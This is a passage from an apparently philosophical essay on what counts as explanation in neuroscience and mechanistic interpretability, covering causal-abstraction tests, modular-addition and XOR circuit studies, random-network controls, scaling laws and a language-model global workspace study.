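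However, varying the answer's probability does not vary the training task. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, allowed a rough comparison because OpenAI had also trained it to reason through problems by rewarding it for good solutions. McCoy and colleagues found that o1 did much better than GPT-4 on the cipher, but its accuracy still ranged from 47% on the least probable answers to 92% on the most probable. It also tended to write more before answering when the answer was improbable.

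This fits the claim that next-word prediction leaves lasting traces, but the two models also differ in other ways, many of them unpublished. A controlled test would train two smaller networks that differ only in their training task. Repeating the original test on the much stronger models of 2026 might reveal little, because a model that decodes every message correctly has no pattern of errors to explain.

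### A mechanics of learning

Some theorists hope to explain much more about networks with general laws of training. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, call this project "learning mechanics". They want a mathematical theory, derived from a description of the training process, that predicts coarse quantities such as overall error without tracking every weight. They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and see the two approaches as complementary.

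Their evidence includes simplified networks that mathematicians can analyse completely. The simplest has two weights, a and b, in a row. It multiplies its input by u = ab, and training should bring u to some target s. If a and b start out equal, and training adjusts each in proportion to its effect on the squared error, then with suitable units of time

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Learning is slow while u is small, then speeds up, and slows again as u approaches s. Starting from 0.01, u reaches half its target after 0.75 units of time if s is 4, and after 2.3 if s is 1. In 2013 Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli showed that larger networks of this type, called deep linear networks, learn the strongest patterns in their data first for the same reason, often in abrupt stages.

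This calculation omits details without showing that they are irrelevant. Deep linear networks have no activation functions, so they can only add and rescale their inputs. Activation functions therefore matter to what a network can do, but finding out whether they also affect the order in which it learns requires studying ordinary networks.

Simon and colleagues also rely on limits, such as infinitely wide layers, where theorists can sometimes prove that a detail is irrelevant. In the 1990s Radford Neal considered a network with one very wide hidden layer and random weights. Its output is the sum of many small independent contributions, so the central limit theorem applies, and the distribution of the weights leading to the output matters only through its variance. This proof applies only before training. Training adjusts the weights together, so they no longer vary independently, and theorists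 need further arguments.

The last of the five lines of evidence that Simon and colleagues give is that different networks often develop similar internal representations. They list this beside critical phenomena and renormalization in physics. So far the resemblance between networks mostly still needs explaining, as Guggenheim's curve did before anyone applied renormalization to it. Simon and colleagues say as much when they write that universal behaviours "clarify which phenomena call for explanation". They also want the theory's limits to be stated, and expect it to break down for many small or specially constructed networks. A mathematical demonstration of irrelevance would also have to specify the conditions under which it fails.

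Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, warn against explanations that fit one curious result and nothing else. One of their examples is double descent, in which a network's error on new data falls, rises, then falls again as researchers add weights. The rise usually disappears if researchers use standard techniques against overfitting, and Jeffares and van der Schaar suggest that the number of weights may be a poor measure of a network's complexity. So even when experimenters have varied a network's size, the number of weights may not explain the result.

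### Why larger language models make smaller errors

Size has a more regular effect on large language models. As they grow, their prediction error falls along a smooth curve known as a scaling law. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore proposed an explanation using a toy model, originally from the AI company Anthropic, that has to store many features of its data in a layer with only m dimensions. A feature might be the presence of a particular word or topic.

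Such a network can store the m most common features perfectly and ignore the rest. Its error depends on how often the ignored features occur. If the frequency of the ith most common feature is proportional to i^−1.5, the total frequency of the ignored features is roughly proportional to m^−0.5, so doubling m reduces the error by about 29%. With a different distribution, the error might not follow a power law.

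Alternatively, the network can give every feature its own direction, even though there are too many features for all the directions to be perpendicular. Researchers call this superposition. How much the features interfere with each other depends on how much their directions overlap. An arrow of length 1 in m dimensions has m components whose squares add up to 1, so if its direction is random, each square averages 1/m. The squared overlap between two random directions therefore also averages 1/m. Doubling m halves the interference and the resulting error for a wide range of feature frequencies.

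Liu, Liu and Gore varied the degree of superposition in the toy model by changing a setting that makes training shrink or enlarge the weights, and the error behaved in these two ways. They then examined four families of openly available language models. The directions these models assign to words overlapped about as much as strong superposition implies, and the avoidable part of the models' error fell roughly as m^−0.9, close to the predicted m^−1.

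The toy model shows that, with strong superposition, the exact frequencies of the features have little effect on the exponent, and the geometry of random directions explains why. It leaves out other details, such as attention and the number of layers, without showing that they are unimportant. Developers usually make a language model deeper when they make it wider, so width is not the only thing that changes. Liu, Liu and Gore also could not vary superposition in the real models, all of which had a lot of it.

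In 2021 Yasaman Bahri and colleagues derived the same exponent without assuming superposition. They analyzed how networks approach the limit of infinite width and found that the error of very wide networks falls in proportion to 1/width. The exponent alone therefore cannot distinguish the two explanations, and the measured overlaps are better evidence for superposition than the exponent is.

Those overlaps also weaken this counterexample to the mapping requirement. In the toy model, m stands for the width of a real layer, and the directions stand for patterns of activity or weights inside the network. A mechanist could therefore call the model an abstract description of the mechanism.

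### Fixed points in recurrent networks

A recurrent network feeds its activity back into itself, so it can retain information about earlier inputs. Its state at any moment is the list of all its units' activities. Researchers search for the network's fixed points, which are states that do not change unless a new input arrives, and check whether each is stable.

A single unit can have several fixed points. Suppose that its activity x follows

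dx/dt = −x + w tanh(x)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. If w is 0.5, the only fixed point is at zero and the unit forgets everything. If w is 2, there are stable fixed points at about −1.9 and +1.9, with an unstable one between them at zero. The unit can now store one bit of information, because it stays on either side of zero until an input pushes it across.

In 2019 Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained thousands of recurrent networks on simple tasks. In one task, a network received occasional pulses on several channels and had to report whether the latest pulse on each had been up or down. With three channels, the network must store eight possible combinations, and it typically does so with eight stable fixed points arranged like the corners of a cube. Unstable fixed points between them govern how the network switches from one to another.

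The networks had four types of architecture, each with different equations for updating its units. The exact shape of the networks' activity often depended on the architecture. But the number of fixed points, whether each was stable, and which fixed points led to which others often appeared to be the same in all four.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues thus varied the details instead of leaving them out, although testing four architectures does not prove that the result holds for all of them. Part of the result is easy to understand without looking inside any network. A network that has to remember eight combinations during a silence of any length needs at least eight states or repeating patterns of activity that it can maintain. These do not have to be fixed points, since a network could store each combination as a different rhythm. The similarity between the networks therefore also reflects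 something about how they learn.

If the task explains why networks arrive at similar solutions, changing the task should change how similar they are. Ann Huang and colleagues tested this in 2025 by varying the difficulty of four tasks and training 3,400 recurrent networks on them. When a task was more complex, networks trained on it from different starting points developed more similar patterns of activity over time but less similar weights. A description of one network's weights would therefore be a poor guide to what it shares with the others. Network size and training method also affected how similar the solutions were, so the task is only part of the explanation.

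## Experiments that map a simpler model onto an artificial network

Neuroscientists testing whether a model maps onto the brain must rely on recordings from a small fraction of its cells, or on scans that blur thousands of cells together. With an artificial network, researchers can read the activity of every unit, overwrite it mid-computation, and see how the output changes. This lets them test directly whether the variables of a simple model correspond to anything inside the network, and whether those things affect each other as the model implies. These tests have shown that a correspondence is sometimes too easy to find, so the results depend heavily on which correspondences researchers allow.

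### A mapping that holds across individuals

Artificial networks first entered the dispute as models of the brain. Networks trained to name the objects in photographs can predict how neurons fire in a monkey's ventral visual pathway. This chain of areas, which runs from V1 through V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), helps the animal recognise objects. Critics doubted that the networks explain anything about vision, since their units have no spikes, ion channels or neurotransmitters. In *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) answer with a revised mapping requirement, 3M++, which keeps the aim of the original and adds two conditions.

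The first condition is that the model must run, meaning that it must produce the behaviour we want to explain when given new pictures of the kind the animal sees. A diagram with one box for each brain area fails this condition because it cannot take in an image and name an object. Modellers may leave out any detail that the task does not require, but a more demanding task may require more detail. For example, a model that matches people's overall accuracy might need more detail to make the same mistakes they do.

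The second condition sets how closely the model has to match. No two monkeys have the same neurons in IT, so a neuron in one monkey usually has no exact counterpart in another. Neuroscientists can still try to predict it from a weighted sum of the other monkey's neurons:

n(x) = a₁n₁(x) + a₂n₂(x) + …

Here n(x) is the neuron's firing rate when the monkey sees picture x, n₁ and n₂ are the rates of two neurons in the other monkey, and the weights a₁ and a₂ are the same for every picture. Suppose n₁ and n₂ are 30 and 10 spikes per second for a face, and both are 10 for a cup. If both weights are 0.5, the predicted rate is 20 for the face and 10 for the cup. Two weights can be chosen to fit almost any responses to two pictures, so the test is whether the same weights also predict the responses to new pictures.

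Cao and Yamins propose finding the strictest kind of transformation that lines up one animal with another, and allowing nothing looser between a model and an animal. This standard excludes a network with a single enormous layer, which can approximate whatever a deep network does but has no separate stages to line up with V4 and IT. They also exclude a seven-layer network that reproduces the input-output behavior of one cortical neuron, because its layers correspond to nothing in the cell.

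The networks that recognise objects do much better. Their last layers predict IT best, their middle layers predict V4 best, and their early layers resemble V1. In IT, the correlation between predicted and actual responses is about 0.7, and Cao and Yamins cite unpublished work that puts the correlation between two monkeys at about 0.8. Squaring these correlations gives 49% and 64% of the variance, so the network explains roughly three-quarters as much variance as another monkey's responses would. Cao and Yamins give 87% but don't show the calculation. They admit that nobody yet knows whether weighted sums are the right standard. Weighted sums are probably too loose in one respect, because they need not preserve the proportion of neurons that respond to faces.

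This is a good answer to the complaint that abstract models cannot map onto mechanisms. Cao and Yamins point out that an experimenter who records only firing rates leaves out the same details as the modeller. They count a bank of Gabor functions as a mechanistic model of V1, although Chirimuuta used the Gabor model as a counterexample. Both classifications are defensible because they concern different questions. If we ask what V1 does to an image, each function in the bank stands for a neuron and its output for a firing rate. Chirimuuta asked why a neuron has a striped receptive field, and the answer depends on a mathematical limit on uncertainty.

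Cao and Yamins leave explanations that appeal to optimality to a companion paper, and they allow that a phenomenon can depend on mathematical constraints as well as on parts. They therefore concede much of what the critics wanted on efficient coding. Their conditions also do not answer Ross's question of why neurons with different channels start firing in the same way.

The evidence for these mappings is also mostly correlational. It shows that the model's variables match firing rates, but under the original requirement the dependencies among the variables must also match causal relations. Testing that in a monkey would ideally involve putting V4 into the state it had when the monkey saw a different picture, then observing the effect on IT. Nobody can do this in a brain, but researchers routinely do the equivalent in artificial networks.

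### Swapping a state between two inputs

Their method is based on causal abstraction, the idea that a network implements a simpler algorithm if intervening on the network has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) defines this formally, but addition on a 12-hour clock is enough to show how the test works.

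On a clock, 9 + 5 is 2. Mathematicians call this modular addition. One way to calculate it is to turn each number into an angle, at 30° per hour, and add the angles. The 9 becomes 270° and the 5 becomes 150°, which add up to 420°. That is a full turn plus 60°, and 60° is 2 o'clock.

Now suppose that we train a network to add three numbers in this way, and we suspect that it combines the first two before it adds the third. We can test this in five steps:

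1. Choose a variable in the simple model. Here it is the angle for the sum of the first two numbers. For 9 + 5 + 4 this angle is 60°, and adding 120° for the 4 gives 180°, or 6.
2. Choose a state of the network that might carry this variable, such as the activity of certain units in a middle layer.
3. Run the network on another input, such as 3 + 4 + 1, and record that state. The angle for the first two numbers is now 210°, and the answer is 8.
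4. Run the network on 9 + 5 + 4 again, but overwrite the state with the recorded one and leave everything else alone.
5. Compare the output with the simple model's prediction, which is 210° + 120° = 330°, or 11.

The predicted answer differs from both 6 and 8, so the network cannot pass by repeating either of its original answers. Researchers try many pairs of inputs and report the percentage of swaps that produce the predicted answer, which they call the interchange intervention accuracy. If the network added the last two numbers first, we would not expect to find a state that passed this test.

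A perfect score would support the claim that the network calculates the partial sum, but it wouldn't show that the network does so by rotation, because a network that looked up the sum in a stored table could also get a perfect score. To test for rotation, we could rotate the state by 30° and check whether the answer moved forward by one hour.

### Two algorithms for one task

Small networks do learn to add by rotation. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues examined a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that they had trained on modular addition. It placed the numbers on several circles and combined their angles. The circles had different frequencies, meaning that the numbers went round them in steps of different sizes. On our clock, a circle of frequency 5 would have steps of 150° instead of 30°.

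Later that year Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that different training settings could produce another algorithm. They called the first one the "clock" and the new one the "pizza". A pizza network also places the two numbers on a circle, but then takes the point midway between them. For 9 + 5, the points are at 270° and 150°, so the midpoint lies in the direction of 210°, half their sum of 420°. The direction is also 210° for 7 + 7, but it is 30° for 1 + 1. All three sums equal 2, so later layers have to treat opposite directions as the same answer. If the two numbers are opposite each other, like 9 and 3, the midpoint is the centre, which has no direction, so the network needs another circle on which those numbers are not opposite. Zhong and colleagues also found both algorithms inside a single network.

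McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, claimed that a single abstract algorithm underlies both mechanisms, which had looked like different solutions to the same task. They base it on the Chinese remainder theorem. On a 12-hour clock, we can identify a number from its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. For example, 9 + 5 is 14, which leaves a remainder of 2 in both cases. On the clock, 2, 5, 8 and 11 leave 2 when divided by 3, and 2, 6 and 10 leave 2 when divided by 4. Only 2 is in both groups, so 9 + 5 comes to 2 on the clock.

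Researchers often train these networks on a "clock" with a prime number of hours, such as 59, which cannot be divided in this way. McCracken and colleagues argue that the networks use approximate groups instead. A unit's input rises and falls as a wave over the possible answers, and the unit is active for the answers near a peak. Waves of different frequencies pick out different groups, and only the correct answer is at a peak of every wave.

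To see how this helps, we can let each wave score every answer by the cosine of its angle from the correct one. With 59 numbers and a frequency of 1, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.994, so a little noise would make them hard to tell apart. Adding a wave of frequency 10 raises the correct answer's score to 2, while its closest rivals, now six places away, score only 1.80. McCracken and colleagues' formula gives five randomly chosen frequencies at least a 90% chance of putting the correct answer ahead by a tenth of its score. For 590 numbers, seven frequencies are enough. They trained networks on clocks of many sizes and found that the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the size.

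Whether the clock and the pizza are one mechanism or two depends on the mapping we allow. They are two if we allow only weighted sums, which always send opposite points to opposite points. The pizza's points for 1 + 1 and 7 + 7 are opposite each other, but the clock puts both sums at 60°, so no weighted sum can turn the pizza's state into the clock's. But if we describe the networks by the groups of answers that make their units active, they follow the same plan. McCracken and colleagues compare this to two programs that search a network in the same order but store their lists differently. The two networks are still a case of multiple realization, like the different circuits that seem to carry out normalization, and the better-chosen mapping shows what the realizations have in common.

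Any unit whose input follows a wave will be active near the peaks, so once researchers have found waves in a network, finding the approximate groups adds little evidence for this common description. The number of frequencies is better evidence because it could have been different. Some simpler networks use every possible frequency, which would be 29 for a clock of 59 hours. The shared algorithm also leaves out details that might matter to someone studying a particular network. For example, the distance of the pizza's midpoint from the centre depends on how far apart the two numbers are, so some sums may be harder than others for a pizza network for a reason that does not apply to a clock network.

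### Too many circuits

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found many incompatible explanations of one network trained on a much simpler task. The network had two hidden layers of three units each and was trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another is to check for each input being 1 without the other and then combine the results.

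Méloux and colleagues tested two such algorithms on the network by swapping states. Both had mappings with perfect scores, 159 in all. The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, deleting parts of the network to look for smaller circuits that still computed XOR. They found 85, and each had on average about 536 consistent interpretations of its units as logic gates.

These totals overstate the disagreement, since two circuits count as different even if they differ only by a harmless extra connection. But the two algorithms do involve different intermediate steps, and both passed the test. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, although the benefit levelled off after four gates. Preferring the simplest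 circuit still left more than one candidate.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an even smaller example of how this can happen. Suppose that two units, A and B, both copy the same input, which is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. If we delete one unit by holding it at 0, the other still produces the right output. Deletion therefore supports three explanations: the network uses A, B, or both. The first two are simpler, but simplicity gives no reason to prefer one over the other, because A and B play identical roles.

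A swap is a better test of these explanations. If the input is 0 and we set A to 1, the network outputs 1. The explanation that uses only B predicts 0, so it is wrong. Setting B to 1 rules out the explanation that uses only A, which leaves only the explanation that uses both units. However, we knew in advance which states to change, and finding the right interventions in a large network may take most of the effort.

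This is a problem for the mapping requirement as well as for engineers. A model meets the requirement by mapping onto the mechanism, but here incompatible models pass the available tests for such a mapping. The standard criteria did not settle which algorithm the XOR network used, even though the network was completely open to inspection. Looking inside a system therefore may not settle questions like the one left open by Sternberg's memory experiment, where response times could not distinguish a serial search from a parallel one.

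### Alignments that fit any algorithm

Larger networks rarely represent a variable in its own set of units. Researchers therefore re-express a layer's activity in new coordinates, swap the values of some coordinates between two inputs, and convert the result back into ordinary activity. A training procedure finds the coordinates that make the swaps work best. Researchers usually allow only rotations, because they assume that networks store information along straight directions. The definition of causal abstraction does not require this restriction, and there is evidence that networks store some information in other ways.

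Sutter and colleagues proved that if the new coordinates can be any reversible function of the activity, every algorithm for a task maps perfectly onto every network that solves it. They make the fairly mild assumptions that one could in principle list all the possible inputs, that different inputs always leave different states in each layer, that every layer can produce every output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. Because each input leaves a different state, a sufficiently complicated function can in effect look up which input produced a state, calculate the algorithm's variable for that input, and choose a new state that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. The algorithm is then in the function we added and may not be in the network at all.

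Their experiments show that this can happen in practice. In one task, a language model has to complete sentences such as "Ana and Ben found a coin, and Ben gave it to", where the right answer is "Ana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Flexible alignments reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights, which could not do the task at all. The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that the network gives the right answers. Rotations came close to 100% accuracy only in a fully trained model, and their accuracy rose during training much as the model's own performance did.

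The flexible alignments had low accuracy when the test sentences contained names not used to fit them. A mapping that works only for the names used to find it is poor evidence of an algorithm that should work for any name. Testing a mapping on new kinds of input is therefore a sensible precaution, although success would not prove that the mapping is unique.

Sutter and colleagues call the underlying problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who look only for linear directions may miss variables that a network stores in some other way, but if they allow any function, every algorithm fits. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to set a limit between these extremes.

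Cao and Yamins's rule suggests a way to limit how loose the mapping can be. Researchers could train a network several times from different random weights, find the strictest kind of transformation that aligns the copies, and allow nothing looser when they map an algorithm onto any of them. This would at least set the limit before anyone saw which algorithm it favoured. It would work badly if the copies had learned different algorithms, as networks trained on modular addition sometimes do, because aligning them might then require a loose transformation.

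### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond. The analysis had not corrected for the number of spots tested. If a researcher tests 10,000 spots and accepts any result that has a 5% chance of arising by luck, about 500 will pass by luck alone.

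*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the same idea to networks with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so an analysis that finds a learned mechanism in it is mistaken. Correcting for chance is often not enough to prevent this mistake, because a random network still contains real information about its input. Different words produce different patterns of activity, from which a researcher can infer something about the text.

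One of the paper's experiments used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's activity. The probes were trained on BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, to predict whether a film review was favourable. They did much better than guessing at every layer. But probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights also did well, and the probes on the real network were not reliably better at any layer. When the property was a word's part of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random copies.

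A third experiment tested whether the latitude and longitude of places could be read from their names. The input patterns of a small trained language model accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. After passing through layers with random weights, they accounted for about 38%. The model's own later layers did clearly better than the random ones, so training had added something, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

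Researchers can guard against such results by also running the whole analysis on randomised copies of the network. With 20 copies, the chance that the real network scores highest by luck is 1 in 21, or just under 5%. For a mapping of an algorithm, the score would be the accuracy of the swaps. The flexible alignments in the Ana and Ben task would fail this test, since random networks also reached 100%. The test can show that training produced the structure a mapping describes, but not that the mapping is the only one, because two incompatible algorithms might both score higher than every random copy.

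### A workspace in a language model

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic tried to map global workspace theory, a well-known model of the human mind, onto language models. According to the theory, most of what the brain does is automatic, but a small part of the information it handles enters a shared "workspace" where many other processes can use it. We can describe this information, keep it in mind and reason with it. Like the cognitive models that Weiskopf defends, the theory describes what a component does without requiring it to be in one place. Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a neuronal version, in which brain cells with long connections broadcast the information.

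Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something that plays the same role, using a tool they call the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The lens measures how a state inside the model affects the model's later output, averaged over many contexts, and so picks out concepts that the model is ready to put into words. The researchers call the resulting set of states the J-space. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, describe it as lying within a band of intermediate layers. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace* (2026) reports that the J-space has all five properties that the researchers looked for in a workspace.

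The mapping is only partial. If the result holds up, the workspace corresponds to a set of states in the network, and some of its causal relations correspond to the effects of those states on the model's output and behavior. But the brain cells with long connections have no counterpart. Activity also passes through a language model's layers in one direction while it computes its next word, whereas the neuronal theory relies on loops to keep information active. Cao and Yamins would accept a more abstract mapping, but a verbal description of a workspace isn't enough because the theory would have to be precise enough to run.

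Some of the five properties are stronger evidence than others. The lens selects states by their effect on words, so it is not surprising that the model can report what is in the J-space. It is more informative if the model also uses these states for reasoning that it does not put into words. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares these states to brain activity that neuroscientists and philosophers call "consciously accessible", but a similar role does not establish that a language model has conscious experiences.

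The researchers also started from the theory and searched for a match, as Méloux and colleagues did with XOR. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, commented on the work in progress, and the report changed partly in response to their questions. Their comments probably made the comparison with the theory more careful, but they don't rule out other cognitive models. Baddeley and Hitch's model of working memory, for example, also describes a limited store whose contents people can report and use in reasoning. To favour the workspace over working memory, researchers would need to swap a state for which the two models predict different results.

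## What researchers call an explanation, and what interpretability asks for

Philosophers on both sides of this dispute support their claims with examples of scientific practice they choose themselves. A mechanist can cite the ion channels behind a nerve impulse and a critic can cite the wagging fingers, but neither example shows how most neuroscientists explain things. Kostić and Halffman (2023), in *Mapping explanatory language in neuroscience*, tried to find out by searching about 2.2 million papers for typical phrases.

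### Counting phrases

They began with three sets of twenty papers that philosophers had cited as typical mechanistic, dynamical or topological explanations. They listed the most frequent words in each set, read them in context, and picked out phrases in which a word for the thing doing the explaining appears near an explanatory verb. "Activity" followed within three words by "control" counted as mechanistic, "dynamic" followed within six by "determine" as dynamical, and "connectivity" followed within six by "shape" as topological. They left out vague relations such as "correlates with". They also ignored words for what was being explained, because all three kinds of paper try to explain the same things, such as movement and cognition.

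They then searched a large database for neuroscience papers published between 1990 and 2021 and counted every paper that contained at least one matching phrase.

| Type of language | Papers | Share of all neuroscience papers |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | 417,422 | 19.0% |
| Dynamical | 34,655 | 1.6% |
| Topological | 32,961 | 1.5% |
| At least one of these | 443,966 | 20.2% |

About two-thirds of the dynamical papers, and two-thirds of the topological ones, also contain mechanistic phrases. Only 26,544 papers, or 6% of the matches, contain dynamical or topological phrases without any mechanistic ones. (In their discussion, Kostić and Halffman put the topological share at about 0.5%, which is roughly the share of papers with topological phrases and no mechanistic ones.)

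The mechanistic share rose until about 2002 and then levelled off. The dynamical share grew slowly throughout. The topological share rose sharply after 2006, soon after Olaf Sporns and colleagues proposed a map of all the connections in the human brain. From about the same time, fewer papers mixed the three types of language. Kostić and Halffman suggest that neuroscientists may have used loose mechanistic language as a placeholder until they had a vocabulary for other kinds of explanation.

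They rightly warn against reading the shares as accurate. Nobody outside the project checked how many matches were real explanations. If the topological phrases wrongly matched one neuroscience paper in a hundred, they would produce about 22,000 false matches, two-thirds of the topological total. A constant error rate would not create a rising trend, but the error rate may have risen too. Brain-imaging researchers began to write much more about "connectivity" in the same years, and the search counts "connectivity predicts" as explanatory even if the author has found only a correlation. The mechanistic phrases are no stricter, since they include "neural basis", which may refer only to where in the brain something happens. One of the twenty papers in the mechanistic set is by Kelso, whose finger experiments are the dynamicists' best-known example.

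### What the counts cannot settle

Even perfect counts would show only how neuroscientists write. Kostić and Halffman distinguish this from the mechanists' other claim, that one can in principle interpret every successful explanation as mechanistic. A mechanist who makes that claim can accept the whole table and say that the 26,544 papers either describe mechanisms in other words or don't explain anything. Counting papers can't show whether their explanations are correct. A search of chemistry papers from 1770, for example, would have found many that explained burning by the release of phlogiston, a substance that does not exist.

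The mechanistic majority does not support the mapping requirement either, because an author who writes that activity in one area controls a response may be giving an etiological explanation, and the requirement does not apply to those.

Usage still helps show whether philosophers have chosen representative cases. Overton (2013), in *"Explain" in scientific discourse*, used text mining to study how scientists use words, as an aid to conceptual analysis, and recommended testing philosophical accounts on randomly chosen cases. To apply this to the present dispute, someone could draw a few hundred neuroscience papers at random and ask people from both sides which counterfactual questions each paper answers and whether its model maps onto anything.

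### Mechanism by definition

Interpretability researchers have put "mechanistic" into the name of their field, which raises the same question of whether the word describes a habit or a standard. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make it a standard. On their definition, an explanation belongs to the field only if it meets four conditions:

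- It is model-level, meaning that it explains the network itself. A chatbot is a larger system that may also include search tools, hidden instructions and several networks.
- It is ontic, meaning that it refers to real things inside the network and not just to ideas that help people predict what it does.
- It is causal-mechanistic, meaning that it follows the process from input to output step by step, without gaps.
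- It is falsifiable.

They contrast causal-mechanistic explanations with explanations by correlation, by purpose and by general law. This would exclude at least the part of an efficient coding explanation that appeals to an advantage, and most explanations by scaling laws. Because the term "causal-mechanistic" combines two ideas that we have had to keep separate, it also leaves no obvious place for explanations that are causal but describe no mechanism, such as the claim that a language model makes more errors when the right answer is improbable text.

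A definition of a field can't show that other explanations fail, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not claim that it can. They say that other kinds of interpretability can be useful. But they also set a goal for the field, explanatory faithfulness, that is more demanding than the mapping requirement. An explanation is faithful to the extent that the intermediate states it describes match the network's activity at each layer, so giving the same outputs is not enough. For example, if a network adds three numbers, a faithful explanation has to add them in the same order as the network does.

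They believe that a network has a single ideal explanation to uncover. This is hard to reconcile with the experiments that mapped incompatible algorithms onto the same small network. They also accept that the best explanation depends on what people want to use it for. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can use a less precise explanation than someone who has to guarantee its behaviour. This is sensible, but it means we can't decide how much mapping to demand until we know what the explanation is for.

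Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, also think that the field ultimately seeks mechanistic explanations. They describe these as showing how regularities emerge from causal structure and, following Kaplan and Craver, contrast them with models that only describe. They are pluralists about how to divide up the mechanism. They deny that a network has one true set of parts and recommend judging each division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. A fine division might help someone control outputs, while a coarser one might help them understand how the network generalises.

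So Williams and colleagues give less support to non-mechanistic explanation than the word "pluralism" suggests. They allow that theorists might aim for other kinds of explanation, but they don't defend any. They also think interpretability researchers should value behavioural experiments more, because a model's unusual errors can reveal which algorithm it uses. But such experiments, like those on working memory, help researchers find mechanisms and are not an alternative to finding them.

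### Safety and functional organisation

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, give a practical reason for wanting a mapping. Most research on explainable AI develops separate tools for separate questions. One tool, LIME, fits a simple model to a network's behaviour around a single input and lists the features that mattered most. Another identifies which changes would have led to approval for a rejected loan applicant. These tools are useful, but they are little help in predicting how the system will respond to a new kind of input. Kästner and Crook argue that this requires knowing the system's functional organisation, the parts that matter and how they work together.

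Kästner and Crook's main example of success comes from Chris Olah and colleagues, who studied an image-recognition network called InceptionV1. They found a group of units that detects curves, spread over five layers and about 50,000 weights. Units that respond to short edges feed units that respond to lines and slight curves, which in turn feed the curve detectors. Olah and colleagues checked that the detectors responded to curves of any colour, then set the weights of an artificial curve detector by hand, following the same plan. It responded much as the original did. This is good evidence for a mapping, because Olah and colleagues could build the supposed mechanism and compare it with the trained one. But the mapping covers only a small part of the network, and Kästner and Crook want an account of the whole.

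They admit that such work is slow and expensive, and that some uses of AI do not need it. They also use "mechanistic" broadly, allowing a part to be a pattern of activity spread over many units and accepting that a fairly abstract description is sometimes enough. In a footnote they even count representation engineering as mechanistic, though its inventors presented it as an alternative to mechanistic interpretability.

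### Starting from the top

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, who defend representation engineering, argue against the mechanistic approach. They point out that meteorologists do not predict the weather by tracking molecules, and psychologists do not explain a decision by adding up the contributions of neurons. They argue that large networks are complex systems too, so researchers should begin with their large-scale properties.

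They also argue that a short explanation of a large model must leave out too much. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, and a paragraph, at less than a kilobyte, is a billion times smaller. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they say, we wouldn't have needed such a large model. The explanation will leave out edge cases, the rare situations that no simple rule covers, and these are often the dangerous ones.

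This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to summarise a whole model, but less so for explaining one behaviour, as the curve detectors show. The problem also applies to representation engineering, which compresses a model even more. Suppose a layer has only two units, and their average activity is (3, 1) when researchers tell the model to be honest and (1, 1) when they tell it to lie. The difference, (2, 0), gives a direction for honesty. Researchers can measure where a new state lies along this direction, or add some of it to make the model more honest. But they cannot use two numbers (or a few thousand, in a real layer) to work out how the model behaves in every edge case.

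The comparison with weather does not support non-mechanistic explanation either. A weather forecast divides the atmosphere into large cells and calculates how the pressure and temperature in each affect its neighbours. The cells correspond to real volumes of air, and the calculated effects to real interactions between them, so the model meets the mapping requirement without representing individual molecules. Similarly, the honesty direction corresponds to a pattern of activity, and adding it can change the output, so an explanation that cites it is at least a very incomplete sketch of a mechanism. Williams and colleagues reject the charge that interpretability is reductionist, on the grounds that a mechanism can be described at more than one level.

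Hendrycks and Hiscott are therefore disagreeing mostly about which parts to study. Their argument is stronger when they review the record of mechanistic research. In a 2020 study of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly matter to a network, one method produced similar maps even after researchers set some of the network's layers to random values. In 2021 another group found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a unit in BERT, but the pattern disappeared when they used a different collection of text. These failures show how easily researchers can believe they have found a mechanism, though they don't show that networks lack mechanisms.

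### Predicting errors

We can test these arguments by asking what each kind of explanation would let someone do. Kästner and Crook illustrate the first use, predicting errors, with CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with text from the internet. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. Ordinary tests had not revealed this weakness, but it became easy to predict once researchers found units inside CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

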